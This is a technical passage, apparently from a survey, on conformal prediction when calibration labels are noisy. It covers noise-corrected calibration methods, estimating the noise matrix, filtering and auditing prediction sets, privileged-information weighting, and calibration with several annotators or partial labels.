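In five-class simulations, Reinert and colleagues compared CRCP and NACP with standard calibration, using four kinds of classifier and two ways of generating the data. At ε = 0.2 and a 90% target, coverage was 91.5% to 92.1% for CRCP and 95.1% to 98.9% for standard calibration. For the logistic regression in their first table, CRCP reduced the average set from 2.88 labels to 2.00. CRCP stopped helping when the noise was very heavy. At ε = 0.6, its sets averaged 4.13 of the five labels, about as many as the standard sets.

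NACP did poorly in the same simulations, with coverage that was too high, between 94.0% and 99.3%. Without any noise, it had 99.2% coverage and sets of 3.1 labels, compared with 90.1% and 1.8 for standard calibration. When ε is zero, the two methods use the same coverage curve and differ only in the safety margin, which should be about two points for 10,000 examples. An excess of nine points is hard to reconcile with NACP's guarantee and suggests a problem with the implementation, so the comparison probably understates how well NACP works. Reinert and colleagues also mention experiments by Penso and colleagues in which CRCP did better with few classes and NACP with many, which agrees with the formulas for the margins.

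Sesia and colleagues tested Adaptive+ with a noise model that was only roughly right. They applied it to CIFAR-10H and treated the human errors as random flips with ε = 0.051, which matches the share of wrong labels but not their pattern, because people mostly confuse similar classes. The researchers calibrated a single threshold for marginal coverage, tested it on 500 other images, and repeated this 50 times. Coverage stayed valid, and the prediction sets became smaller than the standard ones as the calibration set grew. A similar benefit for label-conditional coverage required much more data, since each of the ten classes had only a tenth of the images.

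The correction matters more when the noise is heavier. Reinert and colleagues tested CRCP on CIFAR-10N, the crowdsourced labels on which coverage had reached 99% without correction. They calculated the error rates between classes by comparing the noisy labels with the true ones.

| Wrong labels | CRCP coverage | CRCP set size | Uncorrected set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 89.9% | 1.55 | 2.00 |
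| 17–18% (three sets of labels) | 89.8–90.3% | 1.64–1.67 | 3.00–3.18 |
| 40% | 91.7% | 2.19 | 5.47 |

These results are close to the target, but they may make the method look slightly better than it is. The safety margin alone should have raised coverage by a point or more at 18% wrong labels, and by several points at 40%. Coverage was probably lower than that because people make most of their mistakes on hard images, so a method that treats errors as random within each class overestimates coverage of the hard ones. The margin offset most of that error here, but coverage could fall further below 90% on a dataset where mistakes are more concentrated on hard images.

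Wang tested correction methods that were given the true noise process. The task was to predict from census survey data whether a Californian is employed, using a logistic regression and APS scores. Wang corrupted the labels but not the inputs. The table shows averages for a 90% coverage target.

| ε | Standard coverage | Standard set size | CRCP coverage | CRCP set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.915 | 1.49 | 0.902 | 1.45 |
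| 0.2 | 0.931 | 1.54 | 0.907 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | 0.945 | 1.59 | 0.914 | 1.49 |

The standard results agree with the equation for random flips. At ε = 0.2, the average set contains 1.54 of the two labels, so R = 0.77. The equation then gives 0.8 × 0.931 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.899, almost exactly the 90% coverage of the noisy label that calibration should give. In a companion experiment on the same task, calibration on clean labels gave sets of about 1.44 labels, so the correction removed most of the excess size. The gain is small in absolute terms because a set can contain at most two labels.

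Wang tested the method of Sesia and colleagues separately, against standard calibration with one threshold per class. At ε = 0.2, it raised coverage in the worse-covered class from 0.910 to 0.916 and reduced the average set size from 1.54 to 1.51 labels. At ε = 0.1, the set size barely changed, as one would expect when the safety margin is about as large as the correction. The method can't be ranked against CRCP from these figures because Wang measured CRCP by marginal coverage.

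### When the noise is known by design

Developers rarely know the exact error rates of human annotators. The clearest example of a known noise process is randomised response, a technique from 1965 in which a survey replaces some answers at random to protect its respondents. The organisation running the survey chooses ε, and the replacements don't depend on anything else about the person. Sesia and colleagues name this as an application where it is well justified to assume the noise process is known.

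The matrix M also depends on how common each true answer is, but the organisation can recover this from the records. Under random flips, the true share of an answer is

(recorded share − ε/K) / (1 − ε).

For example, if ε = 0.5 and 14% of the records give a particular answer out of ten, that answer's true share is (0.14 − 0.05)/0.5, or 18%. In a small survey, this figure is also subject to sampling error.

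Label differential privacy is a formal standard for such data. It limits how much more probable any recorded label can be under one true label than under another. For random flips, the ratio is at most

1 + K(1 − ε)/ε.

The survey with ten answers and ε = 0.05 has a ratio of 191, which is weak protection because a recorded answer is strong evidence of the true one. A ratio of 3 protects people much better. It requires ε = 0.5 for a yes-or-no question, which leaves three-quarters of the records true, and ε = 0.83 for a question with ten possible answers, which leaves only a quarter true.

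Uncorrected calibration would be of little use here, because at a 90% target the sets would contain, on average, at least 1.6 of the two answers to the yes-or-no question and at least 8.8 of the ten answers to the ten-answer question. The correction works, but it needs a lot of data when privacy is strong. To keep the NACP margin at two percentage points with η = 0.05, an organisation would need about 50,000 responses to the yes-or-no question and about 660,000 to the ten-answer question.

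The corrected sets cover the answer the respondent would have given without randomisation. If some people misremember or lie, their answers also contain noise whose rates the organisation didn't choose and doesn't know.

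## What can be done when the noise process is unknown?

A developer with many noisy labels usually doesn't know the error rates, and can't learn them from the noisy data alone. With a few hundred clean labels, for example from experts who relabel a random sample, the developer can estimate the noise, set the threshold directly or audit finished prediction sets. Filtering out suspicious examples requires no clean labels, but it can make coverage worse. For marginal coverage, calibrating on the clean labels alone is usually the simplest and best choice. Estimating the noise is mainly worthwhile when each of many classes needs its own threshold.

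### Estimating the noise matrix

The correction for class-dependent noise requires V, the inverse of the matrix M of mixture proportions. Sesia and colleagues estimate V by comparing a classifier's predictions with clean and with noisy labels. They train the classifier on part of the noisy data and measure two confusion matrices on other examples:

- Qₗₖ is the probability that the classifier predicts k when the true label is l.
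- Q̃ₗₖ is the probability that it predicts k when the recorded label is l.

With class-dependent noise, the examples recorded as l are a mixture of the true classes in the proportions given by M. The predictions mix in the same proportions, so Q̃ = MQ and therefore

V = Q × (inverse of Q̃).

Suppose the classifier recognises 95% of real cats and 85% of real foxes. On the noisy data, it predicts "cat" for 87% of the recorded cats and "fox" for 77% of the recorded foxes. Then

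Q = [0.95, 0.05; 0.15, 0.85] and Q̃ = [0.87, 0.13; 0.23, 0.77],

and the formula gives V = [1.125, −0.125; −0.125, 1.125]. This is the matrix for 10% wrong labels in each recorded class. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate, but if it predicted "cat" equally often for both classes, Q̃ would have no inverse.

Most of the uncertainty comes from Q, because clean labels are scarce. In this example, a one-percentage-point error in the measured accuracy on real cats changes the estimated coverage of cats by 0.9 points at the standard threshold. With 50 clean cats, the standard error of the accuracy is about three points, so the estimated coverage of 97.5% could easily be three points off. With 500, its standard error falls to 0.9 points.

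With ten classes, V has 90 unknown entries, and a small clean sample can't determine them all. Assumptions about the noise reduce this number. For random flips, only ε is unknown, and

ε = (a − ã)/(a − 1/K),

where a is the classifier's accuracy on clean labels and ã its accuracy on noisy ones. If cats and foxes are equally common, the accuracies are 90% and 82%, which gives ε = 0.08/0.40 = 0.2. Sesia and colleagues also provide a two-parameter version for labels that form a hierarchy.

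### Plug-in estimate or confidence region

The simplest way to use the estimate is to plug it into Algorithm 1 as if it were exact. This plug-in method has no coverage guarantee, because the theorem for Algorithm 1 requires the true V.

Algorithm 2 restores the guarantee by taking a confidence region that contains the matrix V with high probability, such as 99%, and reducing the correction to allow for every matrix in the region. If the noise is class-dependent, coverage is then at least 1 − α in every class (Sesia and colleagues, Theorem 4).

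This protection substantially reduces the correction. For random flips among equally common classes, the correction is proportional to ε/(1 − ε) when ε is known. Algorithm 2 replaces this quantity with the lower limit of its confidence interval minus the interval's full width. The table applies this rule to the cat and fox problem, where the true ε is 0.2 and standard calibration covers real cats 7.5 percentage points too often.

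| What the developer knows about ε | Clean labels needed | Excess coverage that Algorithm 2 can correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.20 | – | 7.5 points |
| Between 0.18 and 0.22 | about 6,000 | 4.7 points |
| Between 0.15 and 0.25 | about 1,000 | 0.6 points |

The middle column gives the number of clean labels needed for a 99% confidence interval of that width, assuming a very large noisy sample. An additional safety margin covers errors in the score distributions, and it was 3.6 points with 1,000 noisy examples per class. With 1,000 clean labels, Algorithm 2 would therefore set a higher threshold than standard calibration does, even though those labels would be plenty for calibrating directly.

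Experiments by Sesia and colleagues agree with this calculation. In simulations with two classes and ε = 0.2, the plug-in method performed almost as well as the same method with the true ε. The confidence-region version produced much smaller sets than standard calibration only when the clean sample was large, even though the researchers gave it the true value of 0.2 as an upper limit for ε. The plug-in method also kept valid coverage with four and eight classes under the two-parameter noise.

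On CIFAR-10H, coverage also stayed valid with ε estimated from a clean sample one-tenth the size of the noisy calibration set. The plug-in method is therefore the more useful of the two in practice, but developers who rely on it should check the result on separate clean labels.

### If the assumed noise model is wrong

A confidence region accounts for sampling error in V, but not for a wrong noise model. If annotators mislabel only the foxes that look most like cats, the photographs labeled as cats are not a mixture of typical cats and typical foxes, so Q̃ = MQ does not hold.

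A wrong noise model can still give a good correction. In the CIFAR-10H test by Einbinder and colleagues, the classifier matched 93% of the true labels and 90% of the annotators' labels. The formula for random flips gives ε = 0.03/0.83 = 0.036, which implies that 3.3% of the labels are wrong. The real share was about 5%, and the estimate is too low because people and classifiers confuse the same images. But if the sets contain one or two labels on average, the formula with this ε predicts clean coverage of about 93% under standard calibration, as the test found. The classifier's accuracy is the coverage of its top label, so the estimate comes from a gap between clean and noisy coverage. It works well if the gap is similar for slightly larger sets.

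The method fails when the labeller shares most of the model's mistakes. Suppose again that the model's top label is right 80% of the time but matches the recorded label 95% of the time. With ten classes, the formula gives ε = −0.15/0.70 = −0.21, which is impossible. If the software rounds this up to zero, it makes no correction, and coverage stays at 80% or less. But a developer who sees the negative value has a clear warning that the prediction sets are probably too small.

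Sesia and colleagues report that their methods also still worked in simulations with a misspecified noise model. Their theorems don't cover that case, so the size of the error depends on the data.

### Calibrating on the clean labels alone

The developer can also ignore the noisy labels during calibration and run the standard procedure on the clean ones. The usual guarantee then applies to the true label, whatever the noise process. The noisy labels are still useful for training the model.

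The clean examples must be a random sample of the inputs the model will face. If experts relabel only the photographs that annotators agree on, the sample will contain too many easy cases and the threshold will be too low.

A few hundred clean labels are enough for marginal coverage, even with 1,000 classes, because there is only one threshold to set. The resulting coverage has a standard deviation of about four percentage points with 50 clean labels, two with 200 and one with 1,000.

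Label-conditional coverage requires many more clean labels, because each class needs about 50 clean examples to bring the standard deviation down to four points. With 1,000 equally common classes, that means 50,000 clean labels. Rare classes require even more relabeling. If 1% of the photographs show lynxes, experts would have to relabel about 5,000 random photographs to find 50 lynxes.

Experts could save time by checking only the photographs labelled as lynxes, but the threshold would be too low if annotators had recognised only the most obvious ones, as with the abnormal scans.

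Estimating the noise is more attractive here, because every clean label helps to estimate ε, whatever its class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, 500 clean labels and random flips with ε = 0.2. Calibrating directly on the clean labels leaves 50 per class, so coverage in each class has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. For a classifier with 90% accuracy and sets of about two labels, error in the estimate of ε adds only about one point of uncertainty to each class's coverage. With two classes and a single threshold, the two approaches are about equally precise, so there is little reason to rely on a noise model.

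### Removing suspicious examples

A developer may prefer to delete the wrong labels before calibrating. A typical filter gives each example an anomaly score and discards those above a cut-off. Wang shows that the remaining examples represent the data that pass the filter rather than the clean data. Prediction sets calibrated on them for 90% coverage have that coverage for new examples drawn from the filtered data. The filtered data still include some wrong labels, and the correctly labelled examples that remain may be easier than average.

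Suppose a share ε of the examples is bad, and the filter keeps a share p_good of the good examples and p_bad of the bad ones. The share of bad examples after filtering is

ε × p_bad / [(1 − ε) × p_good + ε × p_bad].

With 800 good and 200 bad examples, a filter that keeps 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones leaves 760 good and 40 bad, so the bad share falls from 20% to 5%. If it keeps 95% of both, the bad share is still 20%.

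A filter can also do harm by removing good examples with high conformal scores. Suppose all 1,000 labels are correct, and the filter deletes the 50 examples with the highest scores. The 90% threshold for the remaining 950 is roughly the 855th smallest score, so the sets contain the true label for only 85.5% of the original examples. Wang gives a general formula for this effect. Let F_kept(t) be the share of the remaining good examples that score at most t. Then

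F_kept(t) − F(t) = Cov(example passes the filter, score ≤ t) / p_good,

where Cov is the covariance among good examples and each event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The difference is zero if passing the filter is unrelated to the score. A good filter should therefore remove bad examples more often than good ones, and be neutral toward the score among the good ones.

In one of Wang's simulations with a numerical outcome, contamination lowered coverage to 87.1%. The bad examples had very unusual inputs, so a filter on the input removed nearly all of them. A cut-off that kept 99% of the good examples raised coverage to 89.5%, close to the 89.8% from clean calibration. A stricter cut-off that kept 95% raised it only to 88.6%, because it removed hardly any more bad examples but deleted more of the good examples with extreme inputs, whose outcomes were the hardest to predict. In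 another simulation, the filter kept 94% of both good and bad examples, and coverage remained at 87.5%.

Filters that use only the input can't detect label errors that are unrelated to the input. If annotators mislabel photographs at random, the filter keeps correctly and incorrectly labelled ones at the same rate. If most errors are on blurry photographs, a filter for blur would remove many wrong labels. But it would also remove hard examples with correct labels, and the threshold would then be too low for blurry photographs in deployment.

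A filter that also uses the label can do better. The method in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling* cut the label noise in CIFAR-10H from 4.6% to below 0.9%. It gave higher coverage than the correction of Sesia and colleagues at every calibration size tested. Its prediction sets were smaller with 500 and 3,500 calibration images, and slightly larger with 6,500 and 9,500. In two-class simulations with 10% to 30% random label errors, it typically removed 85% to 95% of the wrong labels and kept 86% to 97% of the correct ones.

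These results don't guarantee coverage. If a filter deletes the 14% of correct examples with the highest scores, the 90% threshold falls and covers only 77% of all correct examples. Random errors are also the easiest to find, because most of them contradict the pattern in the other labels.

Label errors that the model also makes are much harder to find, and filtering can then make coverage worse. In the earlier case, 50 of the 1,000 examples had wrong labels with low scores, which reduced coverage to 85%. Removing the 50 examples with the highest scores would delete only correct labels. Of the remaining 950, 95 would score above the new threshold. The prediction sets would then miss the true label for those 95, the 50 deleted examples and the 50 mislabelled ones, so coverage would fall to 80.5%.

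The developer should also choose the filter on separate data, because choosing the cut-off on the calibration set breaks the rank argument behind the coverage guarantee. Wang proves a bound that allows for choosing the cut-off on the calibration set, but with ten candidate cut-offs and 1,000 remaining examples, it subtracts about 5.5 percentage points from the guaranteed coverage, in addition to any loss from the difference between filtered and clean data. In one of Wang's experiments, a procedure that used up to 512 clean labels to choose a filter never selected one, because no candidate exceeded the target by a large enough margin.

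### Auditing the finished sets

An audit uses clean labels to measure the coverage of finished prediction sets. It works for any method, including the plug-in correction and filtering, as long as the audit examples are a random sample and were not used to build the sets.

Suppose experts check 200 examples and find that the prediction sets miss the true label in 14 of them. The observed coverage is 93%, but this could be partly luck. The exact binomial upper limit is the highest miss rate at which there would still be a 5% chance of 14 or fewer misses. Here it is 10.7%, so the developer can claim coverage of at least 89.3% with 95% confidence, but not 90%. To claim 90% with the same confidence, the sets could miss at most 12 of the 200 labels.

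At the same observed miss rate of 7%, about 300 checks would be enough. With 21 misses in 300, the limit is 9.9%, which certifies coverage of just over 90%. But if the true miss rate is 7%, an audit of 300 examples has only slightly more than an even chance of finding 21 misses or fewer. The next table gives the number of checks needed for an 80% chance of certifying 90% coverage.

| True coverage of the sets | Clean labels needed |
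|---|---|
| 95% | about 190 |
| 94% | about 300 |
| 93% | about 550 |
| 92% | about 1,300 |
| 91% | about 5,400 |

Audits are therefore most useful when noise has made the sets too cautious. If 5% of the labels are wrong at random, standard calibration gives coverage of about 94%, and a few hundred checks will probably confirm that coverage is at least 90%. The developer then doesn't need to know anything about the noise, although the sets may still be larger than necessary.

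Prediction sets whose coverage is almost exactly on target will usually fail an audit. Wang audited sets with average coverage of 89.9% and compared auditing with calibrating on the same number of clean labels, averaging the results over 50 runs.

| Clean labels | Coverage after calibrating on them | Average set size | Average coverage certified by an audit | Audits that certified 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
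| 32 | 91.7% | 1.51 | 76.0% | 2% |
| 128 | 90.7% | 1.47 | 85.0% | 4% |
| 512 | 89.7% | 1.43 | 87.6% | 8% |

Even with 512 labels, an audit certified only 87.6% coverage on average. A developer who plans an audit should therefore aim for at least 93% coverage when building the prediction sets.

If the sets don't have to stay fixed, calibrating on clean labels can provide the same confidence as an audit. With 200 clean labels, the developer can use the 188th smallest clean score as the threshold instead of the 181st. Under the Beta distribution for calibration-conditional coverage, the probability that coverage is 90% or higher is then at least 95%. Average coverage is 93.5%, so the sets are somewhat larger, but there is no risk of failing an audit. Auditing makes more sense when the sets are already in use or when a regulator wants independent evidence.

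The developer can't adjust the threshold after a failed audit and then test it on the same labels, because the new threshold would depend on the sample used to check it. Testing several versions and reporting only the one that passes causes a similar problem. With ten versions, each audit would need a 99.5% confidence level to keep the overall level at 95%.

The audit labels also have to be more accurate than the ones they check. If up to 1% of the experts' labels may be wrong, the audit has to certify 91% coverage to support a claim of 90%. A claim about each class requires a separate audit of at least 29 examples per class, even if the prediction sets never miss.

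## Does it help to know how or by whom each label was made?

Calibrating on just the correctly labelled examples is safe only if they are a random sample. They often aren't, because annotators label easy examples correctly more often than hard ones. Records of who labelled each example, how long they took or what other annotators chose can be used to correct for this. Such records can also help with errors that vary with the input, which can't be identified from a single noisy label per example.

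*Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (Feldman and Romano, 2024) relies on records of how or by whom each label was made. "Privileged information" is information the developer has about the calibration examples but not about new inputs. For example, no annotator has yet looked at a new photograph when the model receives it.

### Re-weighting the correct labels

Privileged conformal prediction (PCP) discards the wrong labels and calibrates on the correct ones, so the developer must know which calibration labels are correct. A hospital might know this if later tests ruled out some of the recorded diagnoses without identifying the right ones.

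Weighting by input can't correct for label noise while the wrong labels stay in. Discarding them changes the mix of inputs, and weights can then restore it. The weight of a calibration example is

P(label is correct) / P(label is correct, given the privileged information).

Suppose experienced volunteers labelled 600 wildlife photographs, mostly taken in daylight, and new volunteers labelled 400, mostly taken at night. The privileged information is which group labelled each photograph.

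| | Experienced volunteers | New volunteers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Correct labels | 540 (90%) | 180 (45%) | 720 (72%) |
| Weight of each correct label | 0.72/0.90 = 0.8 | 0.72/0.45 = 1.6 | |
| Total weight | 432 | 288 | 720 |
| Coverage without weights | 96% | 72% | 86.4% |
| Coverage with weights | 98% | 78% | 90% |

Experienced volunteers labelled 60% of the photographs but supplied 75% of the correct labels. Without weights, the threshold is set where 0.75 × 96% + 0.25 × 72% = 90%, which gives too much influence to the easy daylight photographs. The weights restore the two groups' shares to 60% and 40%, which raises the threshold. If both groups had labelled the same mix of photographs, the correct labels would already be a representative sample, and the weights would make no difference on average.

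The standard weighted method also needs the weight of the new example, because its score is ranked together with the calibration scores. That weight depends on privileged information that doesn't exist yet, so PCP substitutes a high weight from the calibration set:

1. Compute the weight of every calibration example, including those with wrong labels.
2. Choose a small number β (beta) between 0 and α, and take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − β)⌉-th smallest weight as a stand-in for the new example's weight.
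3. Add the stand-in to the total weight of the correctly labelled examples. The threshold is the lowest score at which the examples at or below it hold a share 1 − α + β of this total.

Feldman and Romano use β = 0.005 in their experiments. With that value, the stand-in weight in the example is 1.6 and the total weight is 721.6. The examples at or below the threshold must hold 90.5% of that total, or 653 units, which is 90.7% of the 720 units of real weight. Not knowing who would have labelled the new photograph raises the required share by less than one percentage point.

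Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees at least 1 − α coverage of the true label. The stand-in is lower than the new example's real weight with probability at most β. When it isn't lower, the threshold is at least as high as the one from the standard weighted method, which misses the true label with probability at most α − β. These two bounds add up to α.

### Which errors the weights can correct

The theorem requires the exact weights and some chance of a correct label for every kind of example. It also requires that, among examples with the same privileged information, whether the label is correct is independent of both the input and the true label. This last condition fails if the new volunteers mislabel blurry photographs more often than sharp ones, because the photographs they label correctly are then sharper, on average, than all the photographs they label.

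A variant in the appendix allows such errors by computing the weights from both the input and the privileged information. The error rate can then differ from photograph to photograph, as long as it doesn't also depend on the true label. The class-based corrections of Sesia and colleagues can't handle this kind of input-dependent noise.

Discarding wrong labels still causes problems when the errors are one-sided. If readers record some diseased scans as healthy but never the reverse, every discarded scan belongs to a diseased patient. The remaining data then contain too few diseased patients, even among scans that look alike and have the same reader. The class-based corrections can handle this case if the errors are random within each class, so the two approaches suit different kinds of noise.

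Small violations cause small losses. Suppose that, among examples with the same input and privileged information, no label's probability differs by more than ε between the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones. If the input is still independent of the errors given the privileged information, the loss of coverage is at most the average of

(number of labels in the set) × ε × P(label is wrong).

With two labels per set, ε = 0.05 and 17% of labels wrong, the loss is at most 1.7 percentage points.

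Feldman and Romano tested PCP on CIFAR-10N, using the first annotator's label for each of 50,000 images. About 17% of these labels were wrong. The privileged information was the time the annotator took to label a batch of ten images and the number of different labels that three annotators gave. Coverage was above the 90% target when they calibrated on all the labels, and below it when they calibrated on only the correct ones without weights. PCP's coverage was slightly above 90%, even with estimated weights, but fell below the target when they estimated the weights from the images alone.

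They identified the wrong labels by comparing them with the dataset's reference labels. A developer who had reference labels for every image could calibrate on those directly, so the test shows that the weighting works but not that it is useful in this situation. PCP is more useful when the developer can recognise correct labels but can't replace the wrong ones.

In another test, the researchers added snow, fog or blur to 15% of the images and changed most of their labels, which made 13% of all labels wrong. Calibrating on all the labels gave coverage above the 80% target when the wrong labels were random, and below it when they always came from a few fixed classes. PCP reached the target in both cases because it discards the wrong labels, so their pattern doesn't matter.

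### When the weights are wrong

Developers usually have to estimate the weights. Feldman and colleagues first analyse the case where every weight is off by the same amount, with these effects in the volunteer example:

| Error in each weight | Weights used | Share of weight on new volunteers' photographs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 and 1.6 | 40% | 90% |
| +0.8 | 1.6 and 2.4 | 33% | between 86.4% and 90% |
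| −0.4 | 0.4 and 1.2 | 50% | above 90% |

Adding a positive constant makes the weights more equal, which moves the threshold towards the one from unweighted calibration. If the unweighted threshold is too low, as in the example, any positive error reduces coverage. A negative error is safe if it is smaller in size than the average weight, which is 1 here. If the unweighted threshold gives too much coverage, every positive error is safe.

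A second theorem allows the error in the weights to vary between examples. Its conditions are more complicated, but in simulations PCP again tolerated a wide range of errors when unweighted calibration covered too often and only a narrow range when it covered too rarely, which is when PCP is most needed. A developer can't check the conditions because they depend on the true weights. In one test on a US survey of medical care, PCP with estimated weights fell short of 90% coverage.

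A more cautious approach is to consider every set of weights consistent with the data and keep the widest result. *Generalized Conformal Predictive Systems Under Distributional Shifts* (2026) does this for predicted probability distributions. The guarantee holds whenever the true weights are among those considered, but the predictions are wide when the estimate of the weights is uncertain.

### Replacing the wrong labels

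Privileged information can also help to predict the true label. For example, a detailed pathology report may make a diagnosis nearly certain when the scan alone does not. Feldman and colleagues use such predictions in uncertain imputation, which replaces wrong or missing numerical labels instead of discarding them.

The developer trains a second model on both the inputs and the privileged information. To replace a label, the method takes this model's prediction and adds an error picked at random from those the model made on correctly labelled examples with the same privileged information. Suppose the model predicts 12 doctor visits for a patient whose record is missing, and its errors for similar patients with known records were −4, −1, 0 and +5. The method picks one of these errors at random. If it picks +5, it records 17 visits. Standard calibration then uses all the examples.

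Recording 12 every time would make the outcomes look too predictable, and the threshold would be too low. With the added error, the recorded value behaves like a real outcome plus the difference between two independent model errors. That difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so it spreads out the outcomes and tends to widen the intervals.

The method doesn't need weights, but its guarantee of at least 1 − α coverage has several other conditions:

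- As in PCP, whether a label is correct must be independent of the input and the true label, given the privileged information.
- Given the privileged information, the random variation in the outcome must not depend on the input.
- The second model's errors may be large, but given the privileged information they must be independent of the best possible prediction and of the interval.
- Just beyond each end of the interval, outcomes must be no more likely than at the same distance inside it.

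Feldman and colleagues tested the method on five datasets after removing 20% of the labels in a way that depended on the privileged information. With a 90% coverage target, ignoring the missing labels or filling them in with plain predictions made the intervals too narrow. Uncertain imputation and PCP both reached 90%. In a simulation where the pattern of missing labels was hard to learn, uncertain imputation still reached the target but PCP fell short.

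A developer who doesn't know which method to trust can use the "triply robust" method, which takes the union of the prediction sets from PCP, uncertain imputation and unweighted calibration on the correct labels. The union has at least 1 − α coverage if any of the three methods is valid. All three use the same scores, so the union is equivalent to using the highest of their thresholds. In a simulation that replaced each method with either a perfect or a deliberately broken version, coverage fell below the target only when all three were broken. But the union gives little protection if the independence condition fails, because PCP and uncertain imputation both depend on it. *Conformal Inference For Missing Data under Multiple Robust Learning* (2025) combines weights and imputation differently, by choosing weights that agree with several candidate models at once.

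### Calibrating with several annotators

For class labels, which have no numerical error to add, a developer with several annotators can draw labels at random from the annotators' answers. *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* develops this method, called Monte Carlo conformal prediction. If six of ten annotators say "cat" and four say "fox", each draw is "cat" with probability 0.6.

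The developer draws m labels for each of the n calibration examples and computes all mn scores. The threshold is the ⌈(1 − α)m(n + 1)⌉-th smallest of these scores. With 99 examples, ten draws each and a 90% coverage target, this is the 900th smallest of 990 scores.

If one label is drawn per calibration example, the method is ordinary conformal prediction, and the usual 1 − α guarantee applies to a label drawn in the same way for the new input. Drawing more labels per example makes coverage vary less with the random draws, but the proven guarantee falls to 1 − 2α because multiple labels for the same input aren't independent examples.

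The factor of 2 comes from averaging p-values. A label's p-value is the share of the n + 1 scores, including the label's own, that are at least as high as the label's score. The prediction set contains the labels whose p-value is above α. For the right label, the p-value from a single draw is at most α with probability at most α, but for an average of p-values that probability can be as high as 2α. For example, suppose that whenever one p-value is below 2α, a second one equals 2α minus the first. Their average is then α whenever the first is below 2α, which happens with probability 2α. Such a pattern is unlikely when all the draws come from the same photographs, and measured coverage in the paper's simulations was close to 1 − α.

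A second version of the method guarantees coverage of (1 − α)(1 − δ) for a small δ that the developer chooses. It uses part of the calibration set to estimate the distribution of the averaged p-values, and adds a margin for sampling error. With 500 examples in that part and δ = 0.01, the margin is 7.3 percentage points, so a 90% target in effect becomes about 97%. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) guarantees coverage of 1 − α for any number of draws by replacing p-values with e-values. These are non-negative numbers whose expected value is at most 1 for the right label, and averaging several of them preserves this property.

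The main test used skin conditions, on which dermatologists often disagree. Each doctor ranked the plausible conditions, and each condition's share of the opinion depended on the points it earned from these rankings. A condition alone in first place got 1 point and one alone in second place got 1/2, while tied conditions split the points for their place. Suppose one doctor ranks eczema above psoriasis, a second ties them for first, and a third lists only psoriasis. Eczema gets 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 points and psoriasis gets 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2, so their shares are 43% and 57%. Sets calibrated to cover the top-voted condition 72% of the time fell about ten percentage points short when measured against the doctors' opinions, and Monte Carlo calibration closed the gap.

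### What is the true label when experts disagree?

Suppose 60% of dermatologists would diagnose a rash as eczema and 40% as psoriasis, and a biopsy would show psoriasis. The prediction set {eczema} contains the true label if the majority diagnosis counts as the truth, but not if the biopsy result does.

| What counts as the true label | Coverage of {eczema} | Coverage of {eczema, psoriasis} |
|---|---|---|
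| The majority vote | 100% | 100% |
| The opinion of a randomly chosen dermatologist | 60% | 100% |
| The biopsy result | 0% | 100% |

Monte Carlo calibration guarantees coverage of a randomly chosen expert opinion. It guarantees the same coverage of the biopsy result only if expert opinion at each input matches the true probabilities. If all the dermatologists overlook the same rare disease, no drawn label will be that disease, and the prediction sets may miss it every time. The method treats disagreement among experts as part of the target rather than as error, so it doesn't solve the problem of input-dependent noise.

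The choice of target also changes how to read earlier results. When Einbinder and colleagues calibrated on single annotators' labels, the prediction sets looked too cautious because the majority vote counted as the truth. If the target is instead a random annotator's label, the usual guarantee applies to the same sets, because they were calibrated on labels of that kind.

Annotators' opinions are a reasonable target when no better fact exists, as with whether a comment is offensive. When a better fact exists but is expensive to establish, such as a biopsy result, a small calibration set labeled with that fact is better than a large one labeled with opinions.

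Even with the right target, coverage is marginal and can be low on ambiguous cases. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* uses conformal methods to build credal regions, which give more detail about these cases. A credal region is a set of probability distributions over the labels, such as all those with eczema between 50% and 70% and psoriasis between 30% and 50%. A user can see from this region that experts would probably disagree, whereas the label set {eczema, psoriasis} could also mean that the model is unsure about a case on which experts would agree.

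### Partial labels

Some annotators can only narrow down the answer. A volunteer may recognise an animal as "a fox or a dog", and a shopper who buys one brand of milk doesn't reveal how they would rank the others. *Predictive Inference with Weak Supervision* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) treats such a partial label as a set W that always contains the true label.

They prove that no method can guarantee coverage of the true label from partial labels without producing large prediction sets. The data are the same whichever candidate label in a partial label is true. A method that works for every possible distribution must therefore include each candidate with probability at least 1 − α on average. If every partial label lists at least ten species, the prediction sets must contain at least nine on average at a 90% target.

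Cauchois and colleagues therefore give a weaker guarantee, that the prediction set shares at least one label with W. They give each calibration example the lowest score of any label in W, then set the threshold as usual. If a dog has the partial label {fox, dog}, the prediction set {fox} counts as a success. This guarantee is acceptable for a shop that needs to stock one product each customer would buy, but not for a diagnosis.

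A developer who needs the prediction set to contain the true label can use the highest score in W instead. The set then contains all of W, and therefore the true label, with probability at least 1 − α. The true label's score is always between the lowest and highest scores in W, so the threshold that clean labels would give lies between the thresholds computed from those two scores. If the two thresholds are close, the partial labels are almost as good as complete ones.

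The same idea works with several complete but unreliable labels per example. Let W be the set of all labels that three annotators gave. If the highest score in W sets the threshold at level α, the true label is missed with probability at most

α + P(all three annotators are wrong).

This holds even if the errors depend on the input. Suppose each of three annotators is wrong on 17% of the images, but all three are wrong on only 4%. With one annotator, the worst-case correction for a 90% target would put every label in every set. With three, the developer can calibrate at α = 0.06 and guarantee 90% coverage, although the sets will be large where annotators disagree. The developer needs a reliable upper bound on how often all three are wrong, and the gain disappears if they tend to make the same mistakes.

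## Do the results hold for numerical outcomes, data streams and other kinds of error?

Random errors make prediction sets for numerical outcomes too cautious, just as they do with class labels, and they do the same to thresholds that are continually updated on a data stream. Errors that make the outcomes look easier to predict make both less cautious than they should be. The coverage identity applies unchanged to numerical outcomes, so the sets are again too cautious if they miss the recorded value more often than the true one.

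### Symmetric errors in numerical outcomes

For a numerical outcome, such as a patient's age, the prediction set is usually an interval. A common score is

s(x, y) = |y − f(x)| / u(x),

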